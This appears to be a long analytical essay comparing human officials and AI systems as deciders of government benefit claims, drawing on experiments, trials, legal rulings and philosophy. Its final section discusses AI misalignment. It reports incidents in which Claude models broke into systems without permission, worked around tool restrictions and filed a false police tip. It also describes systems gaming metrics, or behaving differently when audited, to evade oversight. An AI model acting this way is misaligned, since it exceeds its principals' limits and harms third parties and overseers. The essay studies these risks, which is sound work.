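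The teachers also left much of the error in place when they believed a colleague had made it. Anyone who used this experiment to argue for human graders would be judging only the machine, because the teachers checked human grades badly too. Teachers might review grades better or worse in real schools, where they have no list of right answers but have to face the student.

### Automation bias and how to reduce it

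*Automation bias* is the habit of following a machine too readily, and professional training doesn't remove it. Digital Health Insights describes experiments, led by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas, in which an AI system told doctors which fictitious patients it had labeled as sensitive to a treatment. The labels were wrong, and the doctors could have learned this from how the patients fared. But the labels influenced how effective the doctors thought the treatment was, even in an experiment where it didn't work for anybody. The doctors did no better than lay people had in an earlier study.

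Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians deferred more to an AI system when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. To reduce this deference, the agency could require officials to record a decision before they see the system's. But the officials would then have to do the whole job themselves, so the agency would save no staff time.

Warnings require fewer resources. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that warnings reduced how much non-experts adopted an AI system's bias in a simulated medical task. Unlike in the grading experiment, the direction of the AI's errors made no detectable difference, perhaps because participants had no reason to think a missed illness was worse than a false alarm.

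### When people must appeal to reach a human

Reviewing every refusal is expensive, so the agency might let the system decide and offer a hearing to anyone who objects. Claimants can also appeal against officials' decisions, so appeals favour the system only if the tribunal corrects a larger share of the system's mistakes than of the officials'. This is possible, because a human tribunal may be more prone to the officials' misunderstandings than to the system's errors.

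Suppose the officials wrongly refuse 400 people and the system 600. Of the mistakes that reach it, the tribunal corrects 60 per cent of the officials' and 80 per cent of the system's. If a share *a* of the wrongly refused appeal, the system leaves fewer of them without their benefit when

600 × (1 − 0.8*a*) < 400 × (1 − 0.6*a*)

which requires more than 83 per cent of them to appeal. In Michigan, appeals settled only about 7 per cent of the fraud cases. At that rate the system would leave about 566 people wrongly refused and the officials about 383. The agency could make appeals easier, but it can be sure of reaching everyone only by sending each refusal to a person automatically, and it would then have to pay for approval after all.

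### Dividing the work in Swedish breast screening

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every scan. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this procedure or to screening by radiologists and AI together. In the second group, the AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan and helped them spot cancers.

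| | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* also reports earlier results from the trial, in which the combination reduced radiologists' reading by 44 per cent. (The headline is wrong about interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, which were slightly less common with AI.) The trial is the best evidence that a combination can beat the human process it replaces, because the combination found more cancers with less work and no more false alarms. It also relied less than approval does on people catching the machine's mistakes, because the AI mainly directed their attention.

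The benefit to patients is less certain than the gain in detection. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance. Based on the trial's rates, screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, a difference of 1.4, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared before the next screening. The next screening might have caught some of the other extra cancers in time, and some might never have made anyone ill, in which case treating them does harm. It is somewhat reassuring that the improvement was in finding invasive cancers, not the earliest kind, which has not yet spread into surrounding tissue.

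Like the Pakistani trial, this one had no group in which the machine worked alone. Its results give hospitals a reason to prefer one radiologist working with the machine to two radiologists, but don't show whether hospitals still need that one radiologist.

### A test that included the machine alone

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) tested the machine alone in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. They paid Americans to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, with or without GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each was true. They then used the results to predict what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a mid-2026 model with access to the web.

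| Who decides | Accuracy with GPT-4o | Predicted accuracy with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% | – |
| People who see the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 83.0% |
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| AI where it is confident, people with its estimate elsewhere | 74.9% | 86.7% |

Advice from GPT-4o made people more accurate, but still slightly less accurate than GPT-4o alone. Dividing the statements between them was more accurate than either approach, with GPT-4o deciding whenever its estimate was below 33 per cent or above 69 per cent and people deciding the rest. Showing people GPT-4o's estimates for their statements added only 0.2 percentage points, so nearly all the benefit came from the division.

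People did worse than the AI when it was confident, mainly because they trusted themselves too much. Of the statements they rated certainly false, 29 per cent were true. They also spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI rated it certainly true than when the AI's rating favoured neither answer. The researchers calculate that correcting people's overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight they gave to the AI would have added only 0.1. The radiologists, by contrast, judged their own ability fairly well but distrusted the AI. An agency would need to find out which mistake its officials make before it trains them.

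With the newer model, the best division gives people 13.9 per cent of the statements instead of 45.5 per cent, and beats the AI alone by only about 0.3 points. This prediction assumes that people would respond to a given estimate from the new model as they did to the same estimate from the old one. People may have even less to add than this, because when the researchers checked 20 of the new model's apparent errors, 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

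### Why checking may be worth most when a system is almost good enough

To divide cases well, the agency must know where its system is reliable. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) offers a way to calculate the value of this knowledge. "Jagged" means that a system can do well on one task and badly on another that looks very similar.

In the model, tasks lie along a line, and the system has the right answers at scattered points on it. Between two points it estimates from the nearest of these answers, so its expected error, *v*, is largest in the middle of a wide gap. A user gains 1 − *v*/*q* by relying on the system for a task and 0 by doing without it, where *q* is higher if she can tolerate more error. The system's overall reliability, *R*, is *q* divided by the average of *v*.

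A user who can't see the gaps must rely on the system for every task or for none. By Gans's formulas, relying on it for every task gains her an average of 1 − 1/*R* per task, so she does it only if *R* is at least 1. A user who can see the gaps relies on the system only for tasks where *v* is below *q*.

| Reliability (*R*) | User who can't see the gaps | User who can | Value of seeing them |
|---|---|---|---|
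| 0.5 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

Knowing where the system fails is most valuable at *R* = 1, when the system is only just good enough to use for everything. It is less valuable when the system is much worse, because few tasks are worth handing over, or much better, because few failures are worth avoiding. This suggests that an agency should spend the most on careful checking when a system is close to replacing its officials, and less once it is clearly better than they are.

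Agencies can easily misjudge when they have reached that stage. Gans gives the example of a bridge with spans of two and eight metres. The average span is five metres, but somebody crossing spends 80 per cent of the distance on the longer one, so the span she is on averages 6.8 metres over the crossing. Similarly, an agency that tests its system on one claim of each type can underestimate how often ordinary claims fall where the system is weak. It should test a random sample of the claims that actually arrive.

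The model also assumes that the user sees every gap perfectly and without effort. Reviewers such as the Greek teachers see the gaps poorly, and a reviewer who can't see them at all adds nothing, whatever the value of *R*.

### When human review makes a bad system look safe

Policymakers often require human oversight of government algorithms without asking whether people can provide it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, some stress that officials may overrule it, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. Worse, the policies can legitimise bad systems, because an agency that promises human oversight can adopt an algorithm that would otherwise look too dangerous.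 If the algorithm then does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved its decision.

In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the grading experiment, describes the usual promise as "don't worry, a human will check the AI's work." Michigan's experience shows that such checks may offer little protection, since nearly half of the fraud findings its investigators worked on failed the state's later review. But findings the computer made alone failed far more often, so poor human review may still have been better than none.

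Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to show that it suits the decision and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. The demand for evidence is not unrealistic, because Pakistan's courts have shown that a government can run a trial with over 1,500 officials. But that trial didn't measure how often judges caught the chatbot's mistakes.

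The proposal could itself lead to single-institution analysis if only the new system has to pass the test. The agency may have no evidence that supervisors catch its officials' mistakes either. If the system would do less harm without any review than the officials do now, rejecting it because its reviewers are unproven would keep the worse process in place. The agency should test both processes, even if the law gives claimants a right to human involvement for other reasons.

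The agency could test its reviewers using the sample of claims that independent doctors have assessed, since it knows which of the system's decisions on those claims are wrong. It could mix 200 wrong refusals and 200 right ones into the reviewers' ordinary work, without identifying them, and count how many of each they overturn. If they overturn 100 of the wrong ones and 20 of the right ones, they are five times as likely to overturn a wrong refusal as a right one, well above the ratio of 1.13 that the agency needs. It could then run the same test with refusals by officials. The agency should repeat the test after each major update, because a reviewer who has seen hardly any mistakes for months may stop looking for them.

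## When legitimacy counts as well as outcomes

Suppose the agency's tests show that the AI system does less harm than its officials. Some people would still object to letting it decide, because they think only a person should decide whether another person gets help. They would object even if the system made no mistakes, so showing that it has a lower error rate doesn't address their objection.

Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, applies the objection to law in general. If a robot surgeon heals the patient, we accept that the operation was a success, but law's authority may depend on people having deliberated about it. A machine's perfect copy of a judge's reasoning might therefore lack the authority of a judgment. Avery also cites evidence that people see law as less authoritative when a machine wrote it. But people sometimes accept unjust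 courts and reject fair ones, so this evidence can't show whether a machine has the right to decide. An agency can still count acceptance as an outcome, since claimants who distrust its decisions may stop cooperating.

Defenders of human decisions have named several things a machine might not provide: a judge who could be in your place, the real reasons for the result, someone to answer for it, and a government that citizens can understand and take part in.

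### A judge who could be in your place

The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson expected arguments about machine error to weaken as machines improved, so in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* they defend human judgement on a ground that doesn't depend on accuracy. They argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be subject to the same kind of judgement. A juror, for example, knows that she and the defendant could one day swap places. They call this *role-reversibility*, and suggest that courts will be ready for robot jurors when they have robot defendants.

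Juries come closest to this ideal, but most American convictions come from guilty pleas rather than jury trials. A judge with life tenure is unlikely to face eviction. A disability official could fall ill and need the benefit, but an AI system could not, however well it understood illness. The people who design the system and set its cut-off could also fall ill, but they never meet the claimant.

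Meeting an official is not always a benefit. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, points out that a hurried interview with a powerful stranger can be humiliating, and that some people may find more dignity in an impersonal process. Cary Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, adds that eBay customers who use its automated dispute service are more likely to return than customers who never have a dispute. A dispute over an online purchase is a poor guide to how someone feels about losing her income, but the agency could learn which process claimants prefer by letting them choose.

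Suppose officials wrongly refuse eight in every 100 valid benefit claims and an automated system wrongly refuses four. If 1,000 people with valid claims choose an official, about 40 more will be wrongly refused than if they had chosen the system. A claimant who knows this and still chooses an official accepts a risk that falls mainly on her, so the agency has little reason to overrule her. In a criminal trial, the public also has an interest in who judges, so the defendant's preference alone can't settle the matter.

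### The real reasons

Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that we expect judges to be right for the right reasons, and that AI judges would always fall short of this. They might reach the right result, but only through statistical correlations and causal inferences. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, says people want an *aligned explanation*, one that gives the reasons that produced the decision. Without it, two people who look the same on paper may get different results, and neither can tell what to challenge.

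A plan for unemployment appeals in Nevada shows how human and machine reasons can become mixed up. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), an AI tool would read the hearing transcript and the evidence, then recommend a ruling with its own analysis. A human referee would sign the ruling or revise it. The state hoped to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A referee can hardly form her own reasons in five minutes, so the claimant may get a letter signed by a person but containing reasons that no person worked out. If the referee disagrees with the tool, the department investigates the discrepancy. This may uncover faults in the tool, but it also makes signing easier than disagreeing.

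Officials don't reliably give their real reasons either, as Zerilli and colleagues argued about loan officers. Huq adds that governments often give no reasons, for example when police stop someone in the street or the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case.

An agency can also test a machine's reasons in a way that it can't test a person's, because an official who has already seen a claim can't judge it afresh. If a claimant is told that the system refused a claim because it lacked a hospital report, the agency can add a report and run the claim again. If the result never changes, the stated reason was false.

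Giving people clear reasons for a refusal can prevent more wrongful losses than making decisions more accurately. Suppose one system wrongly refuses 600 people and sends vague letters, so appeals correct only 10 per cent of its mistakes. Another wrongly refuses 650 but tells each of them exactly what was missing, and appeals correct 40 per cent. After appeals, the first system leaves 540 people without their benefit and the second leaves 390. Any value that reasons have as a sign of respect for the claimant would have to be weighed separately.

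### Someone to answer for the decision

Nobody can fire or shame software. Hartzog and Silbey, in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, borrow the term *ethics sinks* for arrangements that leave nobody in a bureaucracy accountable. In one example, an AI filter decides which medical bills an insurer will pay, and the patient learns only that she owes more.

Human bureaucracies can be ethics sinks too. Robodebt continued for more than four years, even though its averaging rule was simple enough to explain in a sentence and identifiable officials ran the scheme. Its victims lacked someone with both the power to stop it and a strong reason to do so. For an AI system, a government can fill that role by naming an official who must answer for the system's results and can switch it off. That official need not decide each claim or sign each decision, since a routine signature may only give the agency someone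 to blame, as Green warned.

But this solution leaves out conscience. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of American missiles was false, and did not report it as a real attack. Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI systems have nothing at stake and so no motive to challenge an order. A developer could train a system to refuse unlawful orders, but whoever controls the system could remove that training. Officials' consciences are harder to change, although they often fail, as Robodebt showed. Their value lies in rare cases where obedience would do enormous harm, so a test on ordinary disability claims can't measure it.

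### Citizens who understand and take part in government

The philosopher John Danaher calls government by algorithm *algocracy*. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he worries that citizens will no longer be able to follow public decisions or take part in them. Better performance makes the problem worse, because the more often a system is right, the harder it is to justify letting people who don't understand it interfere. Danaher draws on David Estlund's objection to rule by experts, that knowing the right answer doesn't by itself give anyone the authority to impose it. He considers human review, human enhancement, and partnerships between people and machines, but doubts that any of them would fully solve the problem.

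Few citizens can follow the work of an agency run by people, and most of the participation comes from organised interests. An AI system with a published goal and cut-off could improve on this, even if nobody understood every step of its calculations. Citizens could debate how much worse it is to wrongly deny a benefit than to wrongly grant one, and leave the machine to determine who is too ill to work.

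This suggests that self-government depends more on which decisions people keep than on how many. A country might let a machine decide a million individual disability claims and lose less control than if it let the machine decide what disability benefit is for. But these two kinds of decision can't always be separated, because a system that settles thousands of borderline claims gradually shapes what the rule means.

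### Huq's case for a better decision

Huq examines these and other grounds for a right to a human decision and finds that none supports a general right. People already shape every machine decision by choosing the data and the goal. He says supporters of the right want human judgement specifically after the system has dealt with someone's case.

Their most sympathetic example is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. No one caught the mistake until one conscientious person looked into it. Huq replies that a right to human review would also attract people whom the system had correctly refused, whom he calls the Elizabeth Taylors. If reviewers can't tell the two groups apart, they will correct some mistakes and create others, and a benefit that goes to an Elizabeth may no longer be available to someone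 in need.

His evidence includes American sentencing. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines, which Huq treats as a very simple algorithm, advisory instead of binding. Differences between judges then grew, nearly doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Huq accepts that differences between judges don't by themselves show that the new sentences were worse, but the racial disparities are harder to defend. He also cites studies in which probation officers who overrode a risk formula made its predictions less accurate.

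Refusing to use a machine can also do harm. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, gave in to public pressure and stopped using an algorithm that was very good at finding dangerous water pipes. The people who then chose where to dig found far fewer.

Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human decision. The system would need sound training data, and it would have to meet its industry's usual standards and respect due process, privacy and equality. Coglianese restates this as a right to a better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. His version is closer to comparative institutional analysis, because a system could meet every industry standard and still do more harm than the officials it replaced.

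Either right would be hard for one person to enforce. A claimant needs data on thousands of other people's claims to show that a system is badly calibrated, whereas Catherine Taylor needed only someone to look at her file. Huq would rely on audits of the whole system, which could find faults that reviewers of single cases miss. But these audits would help Taylor only if somebody reopened the affected cases.

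Huq also makes an exception for decisions with an ethical element. In 2020, he thought machines would be unable to make such decisions for the foreseeable future. Cox observes that language models can now imitate moral reasoning, so anyone who wants to keep the exception needs a better argument.

### When nobody is sure what would be better

Cox offers such an argument, but it also weakens the case for human judges. The argument concerns *normative uncertainty*, which means not knowing what one should do even when the facts are clear.

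In Cox's main example, a bystander hacks a runaway driverless car and steers it away from a crowd. It hits a cyclist, who sues her. Under one legal theory, she must pay, because the law shouldn't let anyone use the cyclist's body to save others. Under another, a public emergency is a complete defence. The judge thinks each theory equally likely to be right, and under each the answer is obvious and a mistake would be serious. He reasonably flips a coin, and the bystander wins. But he can't mention the coin in his opinion, because the case isn't a coin toss under either theory and the opinion would be wrong under both. He must instead give reasons that didn't decide the case.

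Cox concludes that the lack of an aligned explanation is no reason to prefer human judges, since even a conscientious judge can't always give one. The argument is strongest for hard cases, but Cox extends it to easy ones, arguing that an opinion every theory supports doesn't reveal which theory the judge will follow next time. Most claimants ask less of an explanation than this. If a woman's claim failed for lack of a hospital report, she needs to know that, and an honest official can tell her.

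Cox argues that picking one view of what makes a decision better ignores how much is at stake if that view is wrong. This is an objection to supporters of machines, who assume that we know what a better decision is or can simply pick a goal and build it in. Suppose the agency is 60 per cent confident that it should count gifts from relatives as income. Ignoring a claimant's gifts does $1,000 worth of harm if that view is right, and counting them does $5,000 worth if it is wrong. The expected harm is $2,000 from counting the gifts (0.4 × $5,000) and $600 from ignoring them (0.6 × $1,000). The agency should therefore ignore the gifts, although it thinks that is probably the wrong rule. A developer who built in the likelier view would count them.

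A developer could build this calculation into the system instead, though people may disagree about how to compare harms across moral views. Cox notes that engineers are already working on systems that are uncertain about their goals and can answer "I don't know". The remaining question is how many cases to settle at once, which Cox calls the *scope of choice*. Different scopes can give opposite results. Cox borrows an example from Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager's work on courts with several judges, and the same thing can happen in the welfare agency. Suppose that, to qualify, a claimant must be unable to work and have cooperated with treatment, and an official finds three readings of the rules equally plausible.

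| Reading | Unable to work? | Cooperated? | Qualifies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |

She meets each condition under two of the three readings, so an official who settles one condition at a time will grant the claim. But she meets every condition under only one reading, so an official who considers the claim as a whole will refuse it.

Cox doesn't offer a general solution. A broad rule fixed in advance probably suits driverless cars, which have no time to deliberate, but courts may exist partly to deal with hard cases as they arise. Tech Policy Press' *Should we leave it to AI to make our hard choices?* draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang's work to argue similarly that delegation should depend on the structure of the choice and the values involved, not on how much is at stake.

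An agency can compare officials and machines even when it is unsure what the goal should be. If one of them does less harm under every plausible view of the goal, the agency doesn't need to know which view is right. If the ranking changes from view to view, the agency has a reason to keep the question open, for example by having the system flag claims on which plausible readings disagree. Those claims need to go to people who have enough time to think about them.

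### Whether AI damages the institutions that use it

Hartzog and Silbey go further than the other critics, calling current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". By institutions they mean the shared norms behind organisations, such as the norms of law behind courts. They argue that AI damages these norms in three ways, even when people use it as intended. Staff who hand over their work to AI lose their skills and have less to pass on to successors. Automation hides moral choices and removes the moments when someone might have questioned a rule. People also deal with one another less, so they lose the trust and common purpose that let an institution adapt.

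Some of Hartzog and Silbey's evidence is suggestive. In one study they cite, 42 per cent of people who received useless AI-generated work from a colleague came to see that colleague as less trustworthy. But the evidence is much too weak to show that AI does this to every institution. In the Pakistani trial, for example, judges who had a chatbot and good training seem to have written better opinions. Langford (2020) argues that critics of automated public decisions should rely on evidence and recognise the trade-offs between human and machine failure. Hartzog and Silbey admit that existing institutions are fragile, slow and expensive, and lose public trust as a result. They don't ask whether a court that takes years to answer loses more legitimacy than one that uses AI to answer sooner.

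The comparison can count some of the damage they describe. Suppose the AI system would save the agency $1 million in each year it runs, but each year has a 5 per cent chance that the agency must withdraw it for the whole year. Experienced officials would do $12 million worth of harm in such a year, and officials who had lost their skills would do $32 million. The loss of skill then has an expected cost of $1 million a year, which wipes out the saving. If the agency could prevent that loss by spending $300,000 a year to keep a small group of officials in practice, it would still be about $650,000 a year better off than without the system.

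Damage to the way people set goals is harder to measure. The standard the agency uses to compare deciders may have come from officials who noticed that a rule was cruel and legislators who listened to them. If automation stops people from noticing such problems, the system may keep scoring well against a standard that nobody would now defend. The agency could reduce this risk by having people decide a random sample of claims from start to finish and report where the rules seem wrong. Their reports would provide criticism of the goal itself, which an accuracy test can't do.

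### How the law draws the line

Many governments have endorsed some right to a human decision. *The right to human decision* distinguishes three forms: a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out in favour of a human decider, and a right to exclude machines from certain decisions. Contesting leaves the machine as the first decider, opting out lets the person affected choose, and exclusion applies however well the machine performs.

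The best-known law is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when European or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. The conditions are stricter for sensitive data, including health records, so a European disability agency would normally need legislation before it could let a machine decide alone.

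Huq read Article 22 as a broad right to opt out. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice strengthened it in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. The court read Article 22 as a general prohibition, which applies even if nobody invokes it. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, because otherwise companies could avoid the law by splitting the work between them. By the same reasoning, a welfare agency couldn't avoid the rule by having officials sign whatever the system recommends.

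In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen Article 22 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Regulators had read the contract exception narrowly, so a company could hardly call automation necessary if a person could make the decision. The Commission's text would let a company rely on the exception even then. The European Parliament and the member states had to agree to the proposal. Britain, which kept the regulation after leaving the EU, went further in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. That law generally allows automated decisions as long as people can learn about them, respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result, but it keeps tighter limits for sensitive data.

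The table sorts these and some other rules by how much they leave open.

| Rule | Who decides | What remains to compare |
|---|---|---|
| US right to a jury in criminal trials | People decide guilt | Nothing, on the question of guilt |
| Brazil's 2025 rule for courts | A judge, though AI may draft | Ways of drafting |
| Wisconsin's 2016 ruling on risk scores | A judge, who can't treat the score as decisive | How much use to make of the score |
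| Germany's general law on administrative procedure | An official, unless a statute allows automation and the law leaves no discretion | Deciders for routine decisions |
| Article 22 | A person, unless an exception applies | Deciders for each class of cases that a legislature might authorise |
| Britain's 2025 law | Either, with a right to human intervention | Deciders for most decisions without sensitive data |

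Fixing in advance whether people or machines decide makes sense when whoever would compare them has a stake in the result. A government that could choose between juries and machines might choose whichever convicted more people, and an agency that keeps the penalties it imposes may too readily believe that its software is accurate. But the rule stays in force even if machines become much better than people at the job. To limit this drawback, a legislature could make a ban on automated benefit decisions expire after five years unless it votes to renew it, and have an independent auditor compare officials with machines before the vote.

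## Delegating to AI systems that may pursue other aims

Legislators usually set up an agency to regulate medicines because they can't judge medicines themselves. The agency may make honest mistakes, or it may drift from its purpose and favour the drug companies its staff hope to work for. An AI system can also go wrong in both ways. *Misalignment* is when an AI system pursues aims that its principals, the people who gave it the task, did not intend.

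An AI system can be misaligned without being malicious. Suppose the welfare agency trains its system to reduce the number of refusals that claimants overturn on appeal. The agency wants better decisions, but the system could also meet the target by writing letters that discourage people from appealing. Accuracy tests might not detect this harm, because the system could still be deciding claims as accurately as before.

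A random sample of claims is a good test of a system that is merely inaccurate, because it will make mistakes about as often in the sample as in ordinary work. A misaligned system may do well on the sample and badly afterwards if its behaviour depends on whether anyone is likely to check. The agency therefore has to include the expected harm from misalignment in its comparison, which is the chance that the system has a harmful aim multiplied by the damage it would do. It must do the same for its officials, some of whom may take bribes or help their friends.

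### Lessons from American agencies

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws on US administrative law because Congress and the courts have long had to control agencies that know more than they do and may not share their aims. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, treat this principal-agent problem as common ground between law and AI alignment.

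American law limits the grant of power itself. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. If the same standard applied to an AI system, an instruction to decide disability claims under published rules would probably meet it, but an instruction to improve the welfare system would be far too vague. Congress must be extremely explicit if it wants an agency to decide questions of major importance. Caputo suggests that people might similarly keep control of some questions about AI, such as which risks are critical and how armies may use autonomous systems. In the welfare case, the legislature could itself decide how much worse a wrong refusal is than a wrong grant.

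Agencies must also give reasons, which allows judges to review decisions that they couldn't make themselves. In 1983 the Supreme Court overturned the US road safety regulator's decision to drop a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts. The regulator doubted that automatic belts would do much good, but it had never explained why it didn't simply require airbags. The justices could identify that omission without working out how many lives the rule would save. Agencies must also give their real reasons, not justifications they thought of afterwards.

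Caputo would also require AI systems that make governance decisions to consider and answer public comments, as agencies must, partly because affected people often know things the decider doesn't.

Congress and the courts can lose the expertise they wanted from an agency by interfering too much, but interfering too little lets the agency pursue its own goals. Americans still disagree about the right balance. In 2024 the Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' readings of the laws that give them power, because it thought deference left agencies too free.

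Reviewing procedure works best when the record is accurate. In 2017 a senior official misled the Australian Ombudsman's investigation of Robodebt, and the scheme continued until 2019. An AI system can easily produce a thorough and reasonable record, whether or not it reflects how the system reached its decision. A false record is riskier for an agency with hundreds of staff than for an AI system, because any of the staff might contradict it.

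### Where the comparison with agencies fails

Overseers influence officials partly through their pay and careers. An official who takes a bribe risks losing a salary, a pension and a reputation, but an AI system has none of these. Its developer can instead change it directly by retraining it, but training can only reward behaviour that the developer can observe. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that when a model does well on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training just taught it to game them.

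A court can also send a corrupt official to prison. But AI systems are not currently legal actors, as Kolt and colleagues note, and concepts such as criminal intent may not suit them. A court may be able to hold the agency or the developer liable instead. Liability gives them a reason to prevent misalignment, but a weak one if the harm is hard to trace or costs more than they could pay.

Corruption usually spreads from one person to another, and each new participant might report it, whereas every copy of a misaligned system has the same fault from the start. This is an extreme case of failure correlation. But copying also helps with oversight, because the agency can run one claim through the system a hundred times, changing only a note about whether an auditor will read the decision, to test whether the system decides differently when it expects an audit.

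The greatest advantage of machines may be that they are easier to inspect. Caputo hopes that tools for examining a model's workings and its written reasoning will give a better guarantee than procedures give for human agencies. Agencies can keep a full record of what an AI system reads and writes, but much of what officials say and consider is never recorded.

### What inspection has found

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows both the reach and the limits of such inspection. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found four cases in which Claude had gained access to other organisations' computer systems without permission during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the exercises and they were connected to the internet.

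Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. It missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth, which Anthropic discovered while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan picked out. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

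Anthropic judged the models' conduct misaligned but narrow. The models kept working on the exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to hide what they had done. But when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of doing real harm and still attacked.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes less serious behaviour. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get around limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the effects were minimal.

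Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, it filled in a Philadelphia police form, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

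These models behaved like an official who reads confidential files without permission in order to close a case. They don't appear to have had secret plans of their own, but their behavior still counts as misalignment because their principals intended them to do the task within certain limits. A welfare system with the same tendency might open medical records without authorization.

Companies have an interest in whether people call such conduct misalignment or a mistake. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, quotes a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress the break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", a position it later retreated from. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached real systems, but not why Mythos 5 continued as evidence grew that a target was real.

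The findings also don't give a rate an agency could use. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, but most of those transcripts probably gave the model no chance to break into anything. In the first search, which covered transcripts where Anthropic thought internet access was possible, the rate was about one in 47,000. Neither rate predicts how a different model would behave in a welfare office.

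### How small the risk must be

Suppose that delegating decisions to an AI system gains the public 100 units a year if the system is sound and loses 20,000 if it is not. If *p* is the chance that it is unsound, delegation pays on average when

100(1 − *p*) > 20,000*p*

which means that *p* must be below 100/20,100, or about 0.5 per cent.

| Chance that the system is unsound | Average result of a year's delegation |
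|---|---|
| 0.1% | +79.9 |
| 0.2% | +59.8 |
| 0.5% | −0.5 |
| 2% | −302 |

Two advisers who agree about the system's accuracy, speed and price could still disagree about whether to use it if one puts the chance at 0.2 per cent and the other at 2 per cent. Doubling the annual gain to 200 wouldn't settle their disagreement, because it only raises the break-even chance to about 1 per cent, which still lies between their estimates.

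The acceptable risk also depends on the period considered. If an unsound system would do all its damage in its first year and a sound one would bring gains for ten years, the agency could accept up to a 4.8 per cent chance that the system is unsound. But an agency that installs a new model every year takes a new risk each time, so the annual figure is the safer guide.

### Why nobody can simply measure it

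The same hidden aim could lie behind all of a system's good decisions, so a million of them do not count as a million separate tests of whether the system is sound. The agency has only one system, or a few similar ones, but it would need about 600 independently built systems that had all turned out to be sound to show by counting alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that the chance of a system being unsound is below 0.5 per cent.

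The agency can use indirect evidence instead. Suppose it initially thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the system is unsound. It then runs a test that sound systems always pass and that catches 90 per cent of unsound ones. If the system passes, the chance falls to about 0.2 per cent, and the agency should delegate. But if the test catches only half of unsound systems, because the others behave well during testing, the chance falls only to about 1 per cent, and the agency should keep its officials. The test has to catch more than about three-quarters of unsound systems to justify delegation, and the agency may not know whether it does.

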